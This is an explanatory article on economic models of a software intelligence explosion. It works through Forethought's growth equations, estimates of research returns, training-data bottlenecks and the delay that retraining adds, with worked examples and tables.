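# Retraining time and self-generated data in models of a software intelligence explosion

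## How models of a software intelligence explosion work

A software intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems doing AI research improve AI software faster and faster, using a fixed stock of computer chips. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would surely follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that an explosion need not follow. Progress can slow down even while machines keep designing better machines, if improvements become harder to find fast enough or if some input to the research runs short.

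Whether progress would speed up or slow down depends on quantities that several groups have built small mathematical models to estimate. Most of these models simplify by assuming that software improvements take effect immediately, although a new AI system takes months to train, and that training data is always available.

### How developers make an AI model

Today's AI models are neural networks, which are large webs of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network performs better. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first collect and clean a very large body of data, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, pretraining, a language model learns to predict this material word by word, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and some ability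 to reason. Pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Post-training makes the resulting model useful. Developers may train the model further on worked examples of a task (supervised fine-tuning), or let it make attempts and reward the good ones (reinforcement learning). The reward can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests. Since early 2025, a growing share of the gains in ability has come from post-training and from letting models work longer on each question, rather than from making the networks bigger.

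Running a trained model, called inference, takes far less computing power than training it. A trained model is a file of numbers, so a company can load it onto many chips and run many copies at once. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimated that the chips used to train a leading model in early 2025 could afterwards run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it, each producing about ten words a second. They expected the number to be in the millions by the time AI could do all of AI research.

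### Why automated researchers could form a loop

In these models, AI progress comes from compute, meaning computing power, and from software, which here covers everything else: algorithms, training data, fine-tuning, the tools around a model and the methods for using it. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. If a new algorithm reaches the same result with half the computation, the same chips supply twice the effective compute.

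People still direct much of the work on software. AI research becomes fully automated when AI can do all of it, and Forethought calls systems at that level ASARA (AI Systems for AI R&D Automation). From then on, better software lets the same chips run more, faster or cleverer AI researchers, who then improve the software further. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's compute could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ, if expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's. But the first systems to match experts may cost more to run, because they may have to think for a very long time about each problem. Forethought considers a case in which thousands of seconds of machine thought yield as much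 as one second of an expert's, so that ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people.

Better chips also contribute to a feedback loop of this kind, but manufacturing and construction take years. Better software can be used in further research almost immediately, which is why the fast scenarios focus on software.

Research gets harder as the easy discoveries are used up, which works against the loop. Chan and colleagues note that in many fields, keeping progress at the same rate has taken ever more researchers. The outcome therefore depends on whether the research workforce grows fast enough to make up for the harder problems.

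### A toy example

Forethought illustrates the race with a deliberately crude example in which all progress consists of writing papers. One AI researcher runs on a fixed set of chips and writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers.

In the version that fizzles out, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last. The second doubling needs six papers, which two researchers write in three months. The third needs 18, which four researchers write in four and a half months. In the explosive version, the number of papers required grows by only 50% each time, so the workforce grows faster than the work.

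| Doubling | Researchers | Fizzle: papers | Fizzle: months | Explosion: papers | Explosion: months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Each doubling in the explosion takes 75% as long as the one before. The times 2 + 1.5 + 1.125 + … add up to 2/(1 − 0.75), or 8 months. The software would become infinitely good at the end of the eighth month if physical limits didn't slow progress at some point, as they must. The arithmetic shows that progress can accelerate despite diminishing returns. In both versions, each doubling needs more papers than the last, and the tipping point is where it needs exactly twice as many.

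The returns to software research, written r, are the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates only if r is above 1. The fizzle above corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the explosion to about 1.7.

Suppose software is doubling once a month when full automation arrives. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, so the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r at 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. Even with r at 0.7, software improves about thirtyfold within the first year.

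### The law of motion

The fullest treatment of this basic model is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden. It replaces the papers with three equations from the economics of growth:

Ṡ = a × R^λ × S^(1−β)

R = (bL)^α × (cC)^(1−α)

L = d × S

The symbols have these meanings:

- S is the level of software, and Ṡ is the rate at which it is rising.
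- R is the total research input. It combines L, the cognitive labour that goes into improving software, with C, the compute available for experiments.
- α is the share of the research input that comes from thinking rather than from experiments. The median assumption is 0.5.
- λ captures the waste when many researchers work in parallel and tread on each other's toes. At 1 there would be no waste; the assumption is 0.6.
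- β captures how quickly improvements get harder to find as software gets better. The median values imply 0.25.
- a, b, c and d are constants that set the units and the starting speed.

The third equation represents full automation. Better software doesn't increase the number of human researchers, but in this model the software does the research, so L rises in step with S. The model holds compute for experiments, C, constant. Whether fixed compute would block the feedback loop is a separate dispute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that the answer depends heavily on whether extra thinking can replace experiments, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the compute bottleneck as one of the strongest objections.

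To see how the pace changes, put the second and third equations into the first and divide by S. Everything that stays fixed collects into one constant, K, and the growth rate of software is

Ṡ/S = K × S^(λα−β)

Now let software double. The growth rate changes by a factor of 2^(λα−β), and the time to the next doubling, which varies inversely with the growth rate, changes by a factor of 2^(β−λα). Two substitutions make this easier to read. Write p for λα, and r for λα/β. Then β equals p/r, the exponent becomes p/r − p, and

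next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

If r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling comes sooner than the last; if r is below 1, each comes later. How sharply the pace changes also depends on p, the number of times the pace of software progress would double if the number of researchers working in parallel suddenly doubled. With the median value of 0.3, twice the researchers would raise the pace by only 23%. In the toy example there are no experiments and researchers don't get in each other's way, so p is 1 and the rule reproduces the example's factors of 1.5 and 0.75.

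Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition more generally. They add up the strengths of all the paths by which better software raises the rate of further improvement, and find that growth sustains its own acceleration when the total exceeds 1. The equations above contain two such paths. One runs directly from S to Ṡ and has strength 1 − β, and the other runs through the automated workforce and has strength λα. Their sum exceeds 1 exactly when λα > β, or equivalently when r > 1.

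### The parameters and what they rest on

Three quantities drive the forecast, with p in a smaller role. Davidson and Houlden gave each a range:

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software, in orders of magnitude | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Returns to parallel labour, p | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

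The initial speed-up is how much faster software improves than it did from 2020 to 2024 once fully automated researchers start work. Davidson and Houlden imagined replacing each human researcher with 30 equally able copies that think 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. In their equations, this gives a speed-up of about 15. Five AI researchers surveyed about the effect on AI progress as a whole gave answers from 2 to 20, which suggests about 10 for software alone. Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of 8 is a little cautious by comparison.

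The estimate of r took the most steps to derive, and those steps are probably the least secure. It starts with a finding by the research group Epoch AI that training efficiency in computer vision doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. Davidson and Houlden doubled this figure, because better training also yields more capable models, and raised it again to 4 for gains from post-training. Then they lowered it to 3, since compute for experiments would no longer be growing, to 1.7, since researchers could no longer pick the easy discoveries that each new scale of hardware makes possible, and finally to 1.2, since returns should worsen before full automation arrives. Adjustments this large leave little confidence about whether the true value is above or below 1, and the range reflects this by putting the odds of acceleration at a little under 60%. A later estimate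 by Ho and Whitfill, which Chan and colleagues report, gives central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI, again with wide uncertainty.

Finally, software cannot improve for ever on the same chips. Davidson and Houlden guessed that training the first fully automated researchers would be two to six orders of magnitude (factors of ten) less efficient than a human lifetime of learning, and that efficiency could improve a further four to ten orders of magnitude beyond the human brain. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork. In the model, r falls by an equal amount with every doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings, and progress slows from there.

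### What the model forecasts

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happened in one year, and in about 20%, at least ten years of progress did. A "year of progress" here means the progress that software and compute together produced in a recent year, when effective compute grew roughly tenfold. Three years of progress is about the difference between GPT-2, which could barely stay on topic, and the first ChatGPT.

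These two results depend on different parts of the model. By assumption, software has recently doubled every three months and supplied half of all progress, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement, or 24 doublings. With the median initial speed-up of 8, a doubling takes about 11 days, and 24 doublings take nine months even if the pace never rises. Three years of progress in one year therefore requires a large workforce and a pace that holds up for most of the year. For ten years of progress in one year, software would have to improve at an average of 20 times its recent speed. Unless the initial speed-up is near the top of its range, that is possible only if the feedback loop accelerates progress further.

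N measures how fast progress accelerates. It is the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles, so a lower N means faster acceleration. From the rule above, N equals 1/(p(1 − 1/r)). Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) gives a rough median of 5 for N, with a range from 2 to more than 10. The median is based on p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, which yields 5.6. This r is well above the overall median of 1.2 because N only has this meaning when progress accelerates, so the calculation uses a value meant to be typical of those cases. But 2.5 looks high even for them. The middle of the stated range above 1 is nearer 1.9, which makes N about 7, and r = 1.2 would make it 20. With an N of 5, software becomes 32 times better before its pace of improvement doubles, which is gradual relative to the gains in software but could still happen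 quickly in calendar time.

The forecast starts from full automation, which AI companies have not reached. Cunningham and colleagues offer a back-of-the-envelope test for 2026 conditions, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising.

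### Two missing steps

In the basic model, a discovery improves the workforce immediately. This is nearly true of a better prompt or a faster way to run an existing model. But a better architecture or pretraining method doesn't improve the workforce until a new model has been trained with it, and Chan and colleagues estimate that a leading training run takes three months or more. At the median settings, software would double about eight times in that period. Davidson and Houlden allowed for training time when they chose the initial speed-up, and they also tested a variant with retraining, but their main equations don't include a retraining step.

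They also contain no step in which anyone produces training data. In the model, data counts as part of software and improves along with the rest. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), also by Davidson, concedes that a large part of the measured progress in algorithms may have been progress in data. Much of that progress in data came from filtering what people had already written and from paying experts to demonstrate their skills. Once AI systems are better at research than any expert, they will have to make the better data themselves, using scarce compute.

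## Where training data sits in the models

The basic equations have no term for data. If making data takes time and chips, their forecasts could overestimate the speed of progress. The size of the error depends partly on how much of the past progress that the models extrapolate from came from better data.

### Data as part of software

Forethought's main model counts data as software, as did Eth and Davidson's earlier Forethought paper. Under this convention, research effort improves data as readily as it improves algorithms, and data cannot run short on its own.

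Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that they don't model whether AI systems would improve software by designing new algorithms or by generating synthetic data, meaning training material that a model produces. As far as they could tell, this simplification didn't bias the results in either direction. But they also describe a possible source of bias, the model's assumption that each doubling of effective compute will keep improving capabilities as much as it has in the past. They call this arguably aggressive, because developers may have to spend a lot of compute on generating high-quality data, which they didn't need to do before. The assumption could also be too cautious if new architectures scale better.

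Better data also accounts for much of the room for improvement in the model. To estimate how far software could go beyond the human brain, Davidson and Houlden listed possible gains in learning efficiency, three of which concern data. The brain takes in very little data for its size, and training on more could cut the compute needed by a factor of 10 to 100,000. Concentrating on relevant material could save another factor of 3 to 10, and better material, including demonstrations of superhuman performance, another 3 to 300. Together, these gains come to between 2 and 8.5 orders of magnitude, out of 4 to 14 for the whole list (Davidson and Houlden then cut the top figure to 10). So about half or more of the room for improvement beyond the brain depends on data that someone would have to find or make, and the model does not separately account for the work of doing so.

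Chan and colleagues use a similar equation and leave out compute and data bottlenecks for simplicity. With averages of Ho and Whitfill's estimates, each doubling of software takes about 76% as long as the last, and the pace of progress rises tenfold in about a year and a half. Elsewhere in the article, they treat data as a possible bottleneck, because the supply of internet data is on course to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028, and people may struggle to demonstrate skills beyond their own. The tenfold figure therefore depends on training material keeping up.

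### Data as work for researchers

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, look more closely at how developers would get the training material. They too define software as algorithms and data. But they forecast one milestone at a time and ask what each would require. One step leads from an AI that matches the best human coder to an AI that matches the best human AI researcher:

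| What the step requires | Probability | Time with human researchers only |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or almost nothing | 15% | 0 years |
| New training environments | 25% | 2 years |
| New training environments that also need more compute | 30% | 5 years |
| A scientific advance, such as learning from less data | 30% | 5 years |

These training environments are RL environments, simulated tasks with an automatic score where a model learns by trial and error. A model might have to replicate a paper, or predict the result of an experiment before it runs. In the 25% case, the bottleneck is designing, building and testing these tasks. Kokotajlo and Lifland also worry that correct answers for such tasks may be very hard to obtain.

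They expect the step to take humans about four years, unless the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Their simulation then has AI make research 5 times faster at the start of the step and 25 times faster at the end, which gives a median of about four months. This assumes AI labour can speed up building environments as much as other research. For the later steps, they switch to a general formula for diminishing returns, which has no separate term for environments. They answer the objection that gathering human data would hold up the whole process by saying that synthetic data will probably ease the problem.

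The speed-up factor also leaves out AI's contribution to generating synthetic data. It compares research with and without AI help, but the team without help may still use AI to generate this data. A shortage of good synthetic data would slow both teams, so the factor wouldn't reveal it.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model. It simulates the automation of coding and then of research judgement, and it implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms. Lifland guessed that modelling data explicitly would make the model's milestones arrive slightly later, at least if synthetic data proved hard to rely on. The model gave him a median of late 2030 for the full automation of coding, but he moved his own forecast to mid-2032, mainly because of possible data bottlenecks and errors in the model.

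*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, later added forecasting methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up work. A revenue trend, like the benchmark trend in the original model, reflects whatever data developers had at the time.

### Data as an input of its own

Cunningham and colleagues include data as a separate quantity in their diagram of AI progress. Arrows join the quantities, and the strength of each arrow is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the other inputs stay fixed.

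The simplest version has three quantities: algorithmic efficiency (A), the rate at which it improves (Ȧ) and the capability of AI systems (C). As in the basic equations, better algorithms affect further improvement both directly and by way of better AI researchers. A 1% change passes through each arrow in turn, so the strength of a path is the product of its elasticities. The condition that the paths must add up to more than 1 then becomes:

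ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

Here ε(Y, X) is the elasticity of Y with respect to X. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency is Ȧ/A, which increases if a 1% rise in A raises Ȧ by more than 1%.

A fuller version adds data, D, as an input to capabilities. Data can change the size of ε(C, A), the response of capabilities to better algorithms, even though it doesn't appear in the condition itself. Whether it changes ε(C, A) depends on how well algorithms and data can substitute for each other. If better algorithms are of little use without more data, a shortage of data reduces ε(C, A).

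An example with invented numbers shows how this could end an acceleration. Suppose ε(Ȧ, A) and ε(Ȧ, C) are both 0.6. The sum then exceeds 1 only if ε(C, A) is above two-thirds. Suppose also that capabilities follow the formula 1/C = 1/A + 1/D, in which the scarcer input matters more. The response of capabilities to algorithms is then D/(A + D). Start with A at 1 and D at 9, and never add any data:

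| A | Response of capabilities, ε(C, A) | Sum | Growth rate of A (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 1.02 | 1.13 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1.10 |
| 16 | 0.36 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Progress speeds up for a little over two doublings, then slows, returning to its original pace by the fourth. If data had doubled every time algorithms did, capabilities would have doubled each time too. The response would have been 1 and the sum would have stayed at 1.2, so after four doublings the pace would have been 74% above its starting level. The AI Futures Model makes this second kind of assumption, and the models that count data as software in effect do the same.

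A need for data can also slow progress without ending the acceleration. If making data always took half of the research effort, progress would be slower at every stage, but none of the elasticities would change. In his 2026 analysis for Forethought, Davidson argues that the loss of human data is a constant handicap of this kind. Data could push the sum below 1 only if the shortage got worse as algorithms improved.

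The data scarcity also has to affect the skills that AI research uses. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. Only the narrow capabilities enter the condition. If data were scarce only for the broad ones, algorithmic progress could keep accelerating while broad capabilities lagged.

In another version of the model, the supply of data can grow because more capable AI raises economic output, or a single company's revenue, which pays for more data. But the diagram has no arrow running directly from capabilities to data, so it doesn't separately represent AI systems that write their own training material. Using this version would also require an estimate of how strongly capabilities respond to data, one of five further elasticities that Cunningham and colleagues say they would need. They base their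 numerical calibration on a simpler version.

### How much past progress came from data

Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency by how little training compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. A better dataset reduces that compute just as a better algorithm does. Measurements of "algorithmic progress" therefore tend to include gains from both.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. At tenfold a year, the compute needed would have fallen a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Ho finds this hard to explain by algorithms alone, because the two models' designs are not that different.

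Better data could explain much of the gain. Ho credits Beren Millidge with the best argument for this view, made in August 2025. Developers have moved from raw web text to heavily processed and often synthetic material, aimed at the tasks they want models to do well. Ho says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data, including RL environments. Surge AI, which sells training data, reached more than $1 billion in revenue.

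For Ho, the strongest part of the case is synthetic data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with only 3% of its training compute. But that 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model. An intelligence explosion would also need new capabilities, and as Ho points out, distillation only reduces the compute needed for existing ones.

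Ho isn't sure that data explains enough. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data, and still found very fast progress.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues offered a different explanation in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). In small-scale experiments, they found that some innovations bring larger gains when developers use more compute. The transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM at 10^15 computing operations, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold.

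Most of that gain comes from two innovations, the transformer and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of data it trains on. On this account, developers made a few important discoveries and then gained more from them by adding chips. The second innovation also depends on data, because the new balance called for more training text relative to network size.

The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, so the final figure relies on extending the trend by five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also did not test the gains from data themselves, but took their estimate from earlier research. Ho thinks both explanations matter, but leans towards data for the year before his essay, when capabilities improved without much growth in training compute.

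If past gains depended on adding compute, many such gains would stop with a fixed stock of chips, and existing estimates of r would be too high. Gains from better data may depend less on compute, and Ho leaves open the possibility that better RL environments alone could drive an explosion.

### Can automated researchers keep up the supply?

If much of the past progress came from data, that could be good or bad for the loop. The hopeful reading is that the measured rate of software progress already includes the work of improving data, such as filtering text, choosing what to mix together and building training tasks. Automated researchers could do that work faster, and adding a separate data bottleneck to the model would then count the same difficulty twice.

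The less hopeful reading is that researchers relied on human writing and expert demonstrations, which automating AI research won't replenish. If so, the past trend overstates what the same research effort could achieve later.

How modellers count research effort may add to the overstatement. Ho and Whitfill counted the people publishing in a field. Chan and colleagues warn that this gives the wrong r if the number of contributors outside the field grew at a different rate. Such counts usually exclude people who write and grade training data. If their work grew faster than the number of researchers, total effort rose faster than the estimates assume, and the true r is lower.

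Another argument is that data was never going to be the constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite Ho and others (2024), who argued that most algorithmic progress has been "data-augmenting", meaning that newer methods learn more from the same data. In the invented example, this would be like D growing along with A without anyone collecting new data.

In his 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho calls the finding that most gains came from using data more efficiently "pretty weak evidence". The margins of error were very wide, and small changes to the calculation sometimes reversed the result. He also considers the finding consistent with the view that the data itself got better. A study that compares model size, amount of data and performance would struggle to separate the two explanations, because learning twice as much from a page looks the same as having a page that is twice as useful.

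A fairly small loss could matter if r is close to 1. Forethought's median estimate of r is 1.2. If a sixth of past software doublings came from data that automated researchers couldn't supply or replace, r would fall to 1, and progress would no longer accelerate. If r were 1.9, the share would have to be nearly half.

Some replacement is already happening through reinforcement learning in mathematics and coding. Chan and colleagues note that AI research offers similar feedback, because an AI agent can test a change and measure the result. This makes the hopeful reading more plausible for AI research than for fields such as biology, where feedback can be slower and more expensive.

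## Adding retraining to the feedback loop

A new pretraining method reaches the AI workforce only after a training run that occupies large data centres for months. Eth and Davidson regard this delay and the limited compute for experiments as the two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. There may be a limit to how much each generation of AI researchers can improve on itself when designing its successor. If the successor then takes months to train, the feedback loop completes only a few cycles a year, no matter how fast the researchers think.

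Eth and Davidson offer two answers. First, some improvements don't need a new model. Automated researchers could write better prompts, build better tools around an existing model or briefly fine-tune it, and they might learn to modify parts of a trained network directly. Second, training can get faster. If research makes training 30 times as efficient, a developer could cut a two-month run to 20 days and use the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable.

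If each training run is shorter than the last by the same proportion, even an endless series of runs takes a finite time. Suppose the first run takes two months and each later run takes k times as long as the one before, where k is less than 1. The whole series then takes 2/(1 − k) months, which is 20 months if k is 0.9 and 8 months if k is 0.75. Eth and Davidson conclude that retraining would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

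They hold this view tentatively. The argument needs k to stay below 1 while r stays above 1, but any gain used to shorten training runs can't also be used to improve the researchers. They concede that keeping r above 1 might prevent runs from getting ever shorter. Given both obstacles, they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stays fixed and nobody steps in to stop it.

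### Spending one doubling on shorter training

Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as rough, estimates how much of the gain has to go into shorter training runs. He starts from N, the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles, and uses his median estimate of 5.

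A developer might spend nine months on research and then three months training the next model. (These numbers are invented, but Davidson notes that leading runs take about three months and that one to two years pass between frontier models.) For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, both steps must take half as long. After five doublings of software, the AI researchers work twice as fast, so the research takes four and a half months. Faster research alone doesn't shorten the training run, which still takes three months.

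To shorten training, the developer needs a sixth doubling of training efficiency. Normally a doubling is used to train a model with twice the effective compute. The developer could instead train an equally capable model with half the computation, which takes the same chips half the time. After six doublings, the cycle is down to 4.5 + 1.5 = 6 months, but the models are only five doublings better because the sixth was used to shorten training.

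The same reasoning works for any N. Let s be the share of software doublings that go into shorter training. After x doublings, training time has halved sx times. The other (1 − s)x doublings have gone into capability, so the pace of research has doubled (1 − s)x/N times. The two steps speed up together if

sx = (1 − s)x/N, which gives s = 1/(N + 1)

The pace of the whole loop then doubles once every N + 1 doublings of software. At N = 5, one software doubling in six goes toward shortening training. In Eth and Davidson's thirtyfold example, about a third of the doublings do, which is the right split for an N of about 2.

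In this analysis, retraining can make acceleration more gradual but cannot turn it into deceleration, because N + 1 is positive whenever N is. If the pace doubles every N doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the last, so the doubling times form a geometric series. At N = 5, the ratio is 0.871 and the whole infinite series takes 1/(1 − 0.871), or 7.7, times as long as the first doubling. At N = 6, the ratio is 0.891 and the series takes 9.2 times as long as the first doubling.

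| N without retraining | Total time, in first doublings | N with retraining | Total time, in first doublings | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 3.4 | 71% |
| 2 | 3.4 | 3 | 4.8 | 42% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 6 | 9.2 | 19% |
| 10 | 14.9 | 11 | 16.4 | 10% |

This agrees with Davidson's estimate that acceleration takes about 20% longer at his median, and with his warning that retraining matters more in aggressive scenarios. The percentages differ a lot between rows, but in every row retraining adds a delay of about 1.4 times the length of the first doubling.

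With Davidson and Houlden's median initial speed-up, software doubles in 11 days when full automation arrives, so that regularity implies a total delay of about 16 days. But a single leading training run currently takes about three months, so a delay this short requires training runs to have already become very short by the time the explosion starts.

### A simulation that starts with a long training run

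Davidson also built two spreadsheet models, which give a much longer delay. In the one with retraining, a developer has just trained the first system that can fully automate AI research, in a 100-day run that used 10^29 computing operations. The developer then uses half of the same chips to run automated researchers that look for better algorithms, and the other half to keep training the system.

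In this model, the developer keeps training its existing system rather than starting from scratch. As algorithms improve, each new training operation adds more effective compute. The productivity of the AI researchers rises in proportion to the total effective compute used to train the system so far.

Progress is slow at first because the original 100 days of training make up most of that total. Half the chips add only 0.5% a day to the original run, so with unchanged algorithms they would need 200 days to double it. After 60 days, the algorithms are about four times as good, yet the total has risen only from 1 × 10^29 to 1.6 × 10^29. It reaches 2.5 × 10^29 after 100 days and 1.3 × 10^30 after 200. (Davidson's text gives a hundredfold rise by day 200, but his table shows thirteenfold.) Growth is faster by then because better algorithms raise the value of each day's training, which makes the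 researchers more productive, so they find further improvements sooner.

In the other spreadsheet, every discovery improves the researchers immediately. Davidson thinks this fairly describes better prompting, better use of tools and more efficient ways to run a model, and perhaps fine-tuning. Both versions start at the same pace, which in his main case would double software in 35 days if the workforce stayed as it was on the first day. The difference in results therefore comes from the wait before discoveries reach the workforce.

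The table shows how many months pass before software becomes infinitely good in the model. In reality, it would run into some other limit instead. The last column shows the N + 1 rule's predictions, based on the figures without retraining.

| N | Initial doubling time (months) | No retraining | First run 100 days | First run 30 days | N + 1 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 | 8 | 27 | 16 | 9.7 |
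| 3 | 1.2 | 5 | 16 | 10 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 3 | 10 | – | 4.3 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 2.0 |

(In Davidson's table for the 30-day run, the row label describes how many times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. That would be r, not N. The numbers only make sense as N, since they match the earlier table exactly when there is no retraining, and since a higher r should make the explosion faster rather than slower.)

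Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and about twice as long if it lasts 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless training runs have already become shorter. In the table, only one case with a 100-day first run finishes in under ten months. It assumes an N of 1.5 and software that doubles in about two weeks, values he regards as very extreme. He also leaves out improvements in post-training and in the cost of running models, which could allow a very fast explosion without retraining from scratch.

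The spreadsheet is lenient about retraining, because a developer that changes a model's architecture generally can't carry over the old weights and so loses the earlier training. Davidson links to a version of the model by Ege Erdil in which developers have to train every new model from scratch, but Davidson reports no results from it. According to Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress.

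A calculation with Davidson's numbers shows how training from scratch slows progress. Suppose the developer waits 60 days, until its algorithms are four times as good, and then trains a new model on half its chips. Those chips supply 2% of the original run's effective compute each day, so the new model needs 50 days, until day 110, to match the system the developer had at the beginning. The continuously trained system was already two and a half times ahead by day 100. Waiting longer before starting would give the new model better algorithms, but the researchers would have to work with the old one in the meantime.

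### Gradual and sudden automation

Davidson attributes the gap between his two methods to how suddenly automation arrives. Under the N + 1 rule, training time shrinks in proportion as software progress speeds up, including before full automation. The simulation starts with software improving about ten times as fast as today, but with a training run still at today's length of 100 days. If training time had shrunk in proportion, the run would already take only 10 days.

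So the rule fits a world where AI takes over research gradually. Software progress speeds up over several years, new models go out of date sooner, and developers shorten their training runs as they go. The simulation fits a world where a new system can unexpectedly do everything, and the developer had no reason to prepare for faster cycles.

The 30-day results partly support this explanation, since the slowdown falls from threefold to twofold. But a twofold slowdown is still well above the 20% to 50% that the rule predicts for these values of N, even though a 30-day run is shorter than the initial doubling time in most of the cases.

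Part of the remaining gap probably arises because adding a training step also makes the first cycle longer. The rule leaves this out because it compares two explosions whose first doubling takes equally long, so it only counts the loss of acceleration. In the example above, going from nine months of research to a twelve-month cycle adds a third more time before the acceleration changes. The 20% figure is therefore not enough by itself to work out how many months retraining adds, even if automation is gradual.

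*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out that AI companies already report faster research from using their own systems, so some version of the loop is running before full automation. This is evidence that automation will be gradual. But gradual automation only helps if developers shorten their training runs, which have been getting longer. Epoch AI estimated that the length of leading runs was growing by a factor of 1.4 a year.

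That trend comes from a period when a model stayed useful for longer. Eth and Davidson expect companies to shift heavily towards finishing training runs early once progress is fast enough to make a system obsolete within weeks. They may well be right, but Davidson's smaller estimate depends on this prediction about how companies will behave. On current evidence, his rule describes how automation arrives better than his simulation does, but the simulation is more accurate about how long a training run lasts at that point.

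Gradual automation also works against an explosion, because weaker AI systems would find many of the easier improvements before full automation. Software would then be closer to its limits, and r lower, when the feedback loop closes. Davidson and Houlden tested a gradual build-up in a separate variant of their model and still found that three years of progress within one year was likely and ten years of progress was not. In that variant, gradual automation makes retraining less of an obstacle only if one also assumes the shorter training runs.

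### The retraining variant in Forethought's main model

Davidson and Houlden put the N + 1 rule into their larger model to see whether it changed the forecast. In that model, each doubling of software takes 2^x times as long as the last, where x = p(1/r − 1). When progress accelerates, x is negative and equals −1/N. To change N into N + 1, they replace x with

x/(1 + |x|)

If N is 5, x is −1/5 and the new exponent is −1/6, as it should be.

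The derivation in their appendix contains a sign error. It equates x with 1/N and treats x as positive when progress accelerates, although x is negative whenever r is above 1. Taken literally, the formula they derive for the accelerating case, x/(1 + x), would turn an N of 5 into 4, and retraining would speed the explosion up. The error does no damage, because the final formula uses the absolute value of x and comes out right in both directions. (It also has λ where p belongs.)

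They then reran the simulations and found almost no change:

| Progress | In one year, with retraining | In one year, without | In four months, with retraining | In four months, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | 57% | 56% | 41% | 41% |
| At least ten years' worth | 19% | 17% | 14% | 12% |

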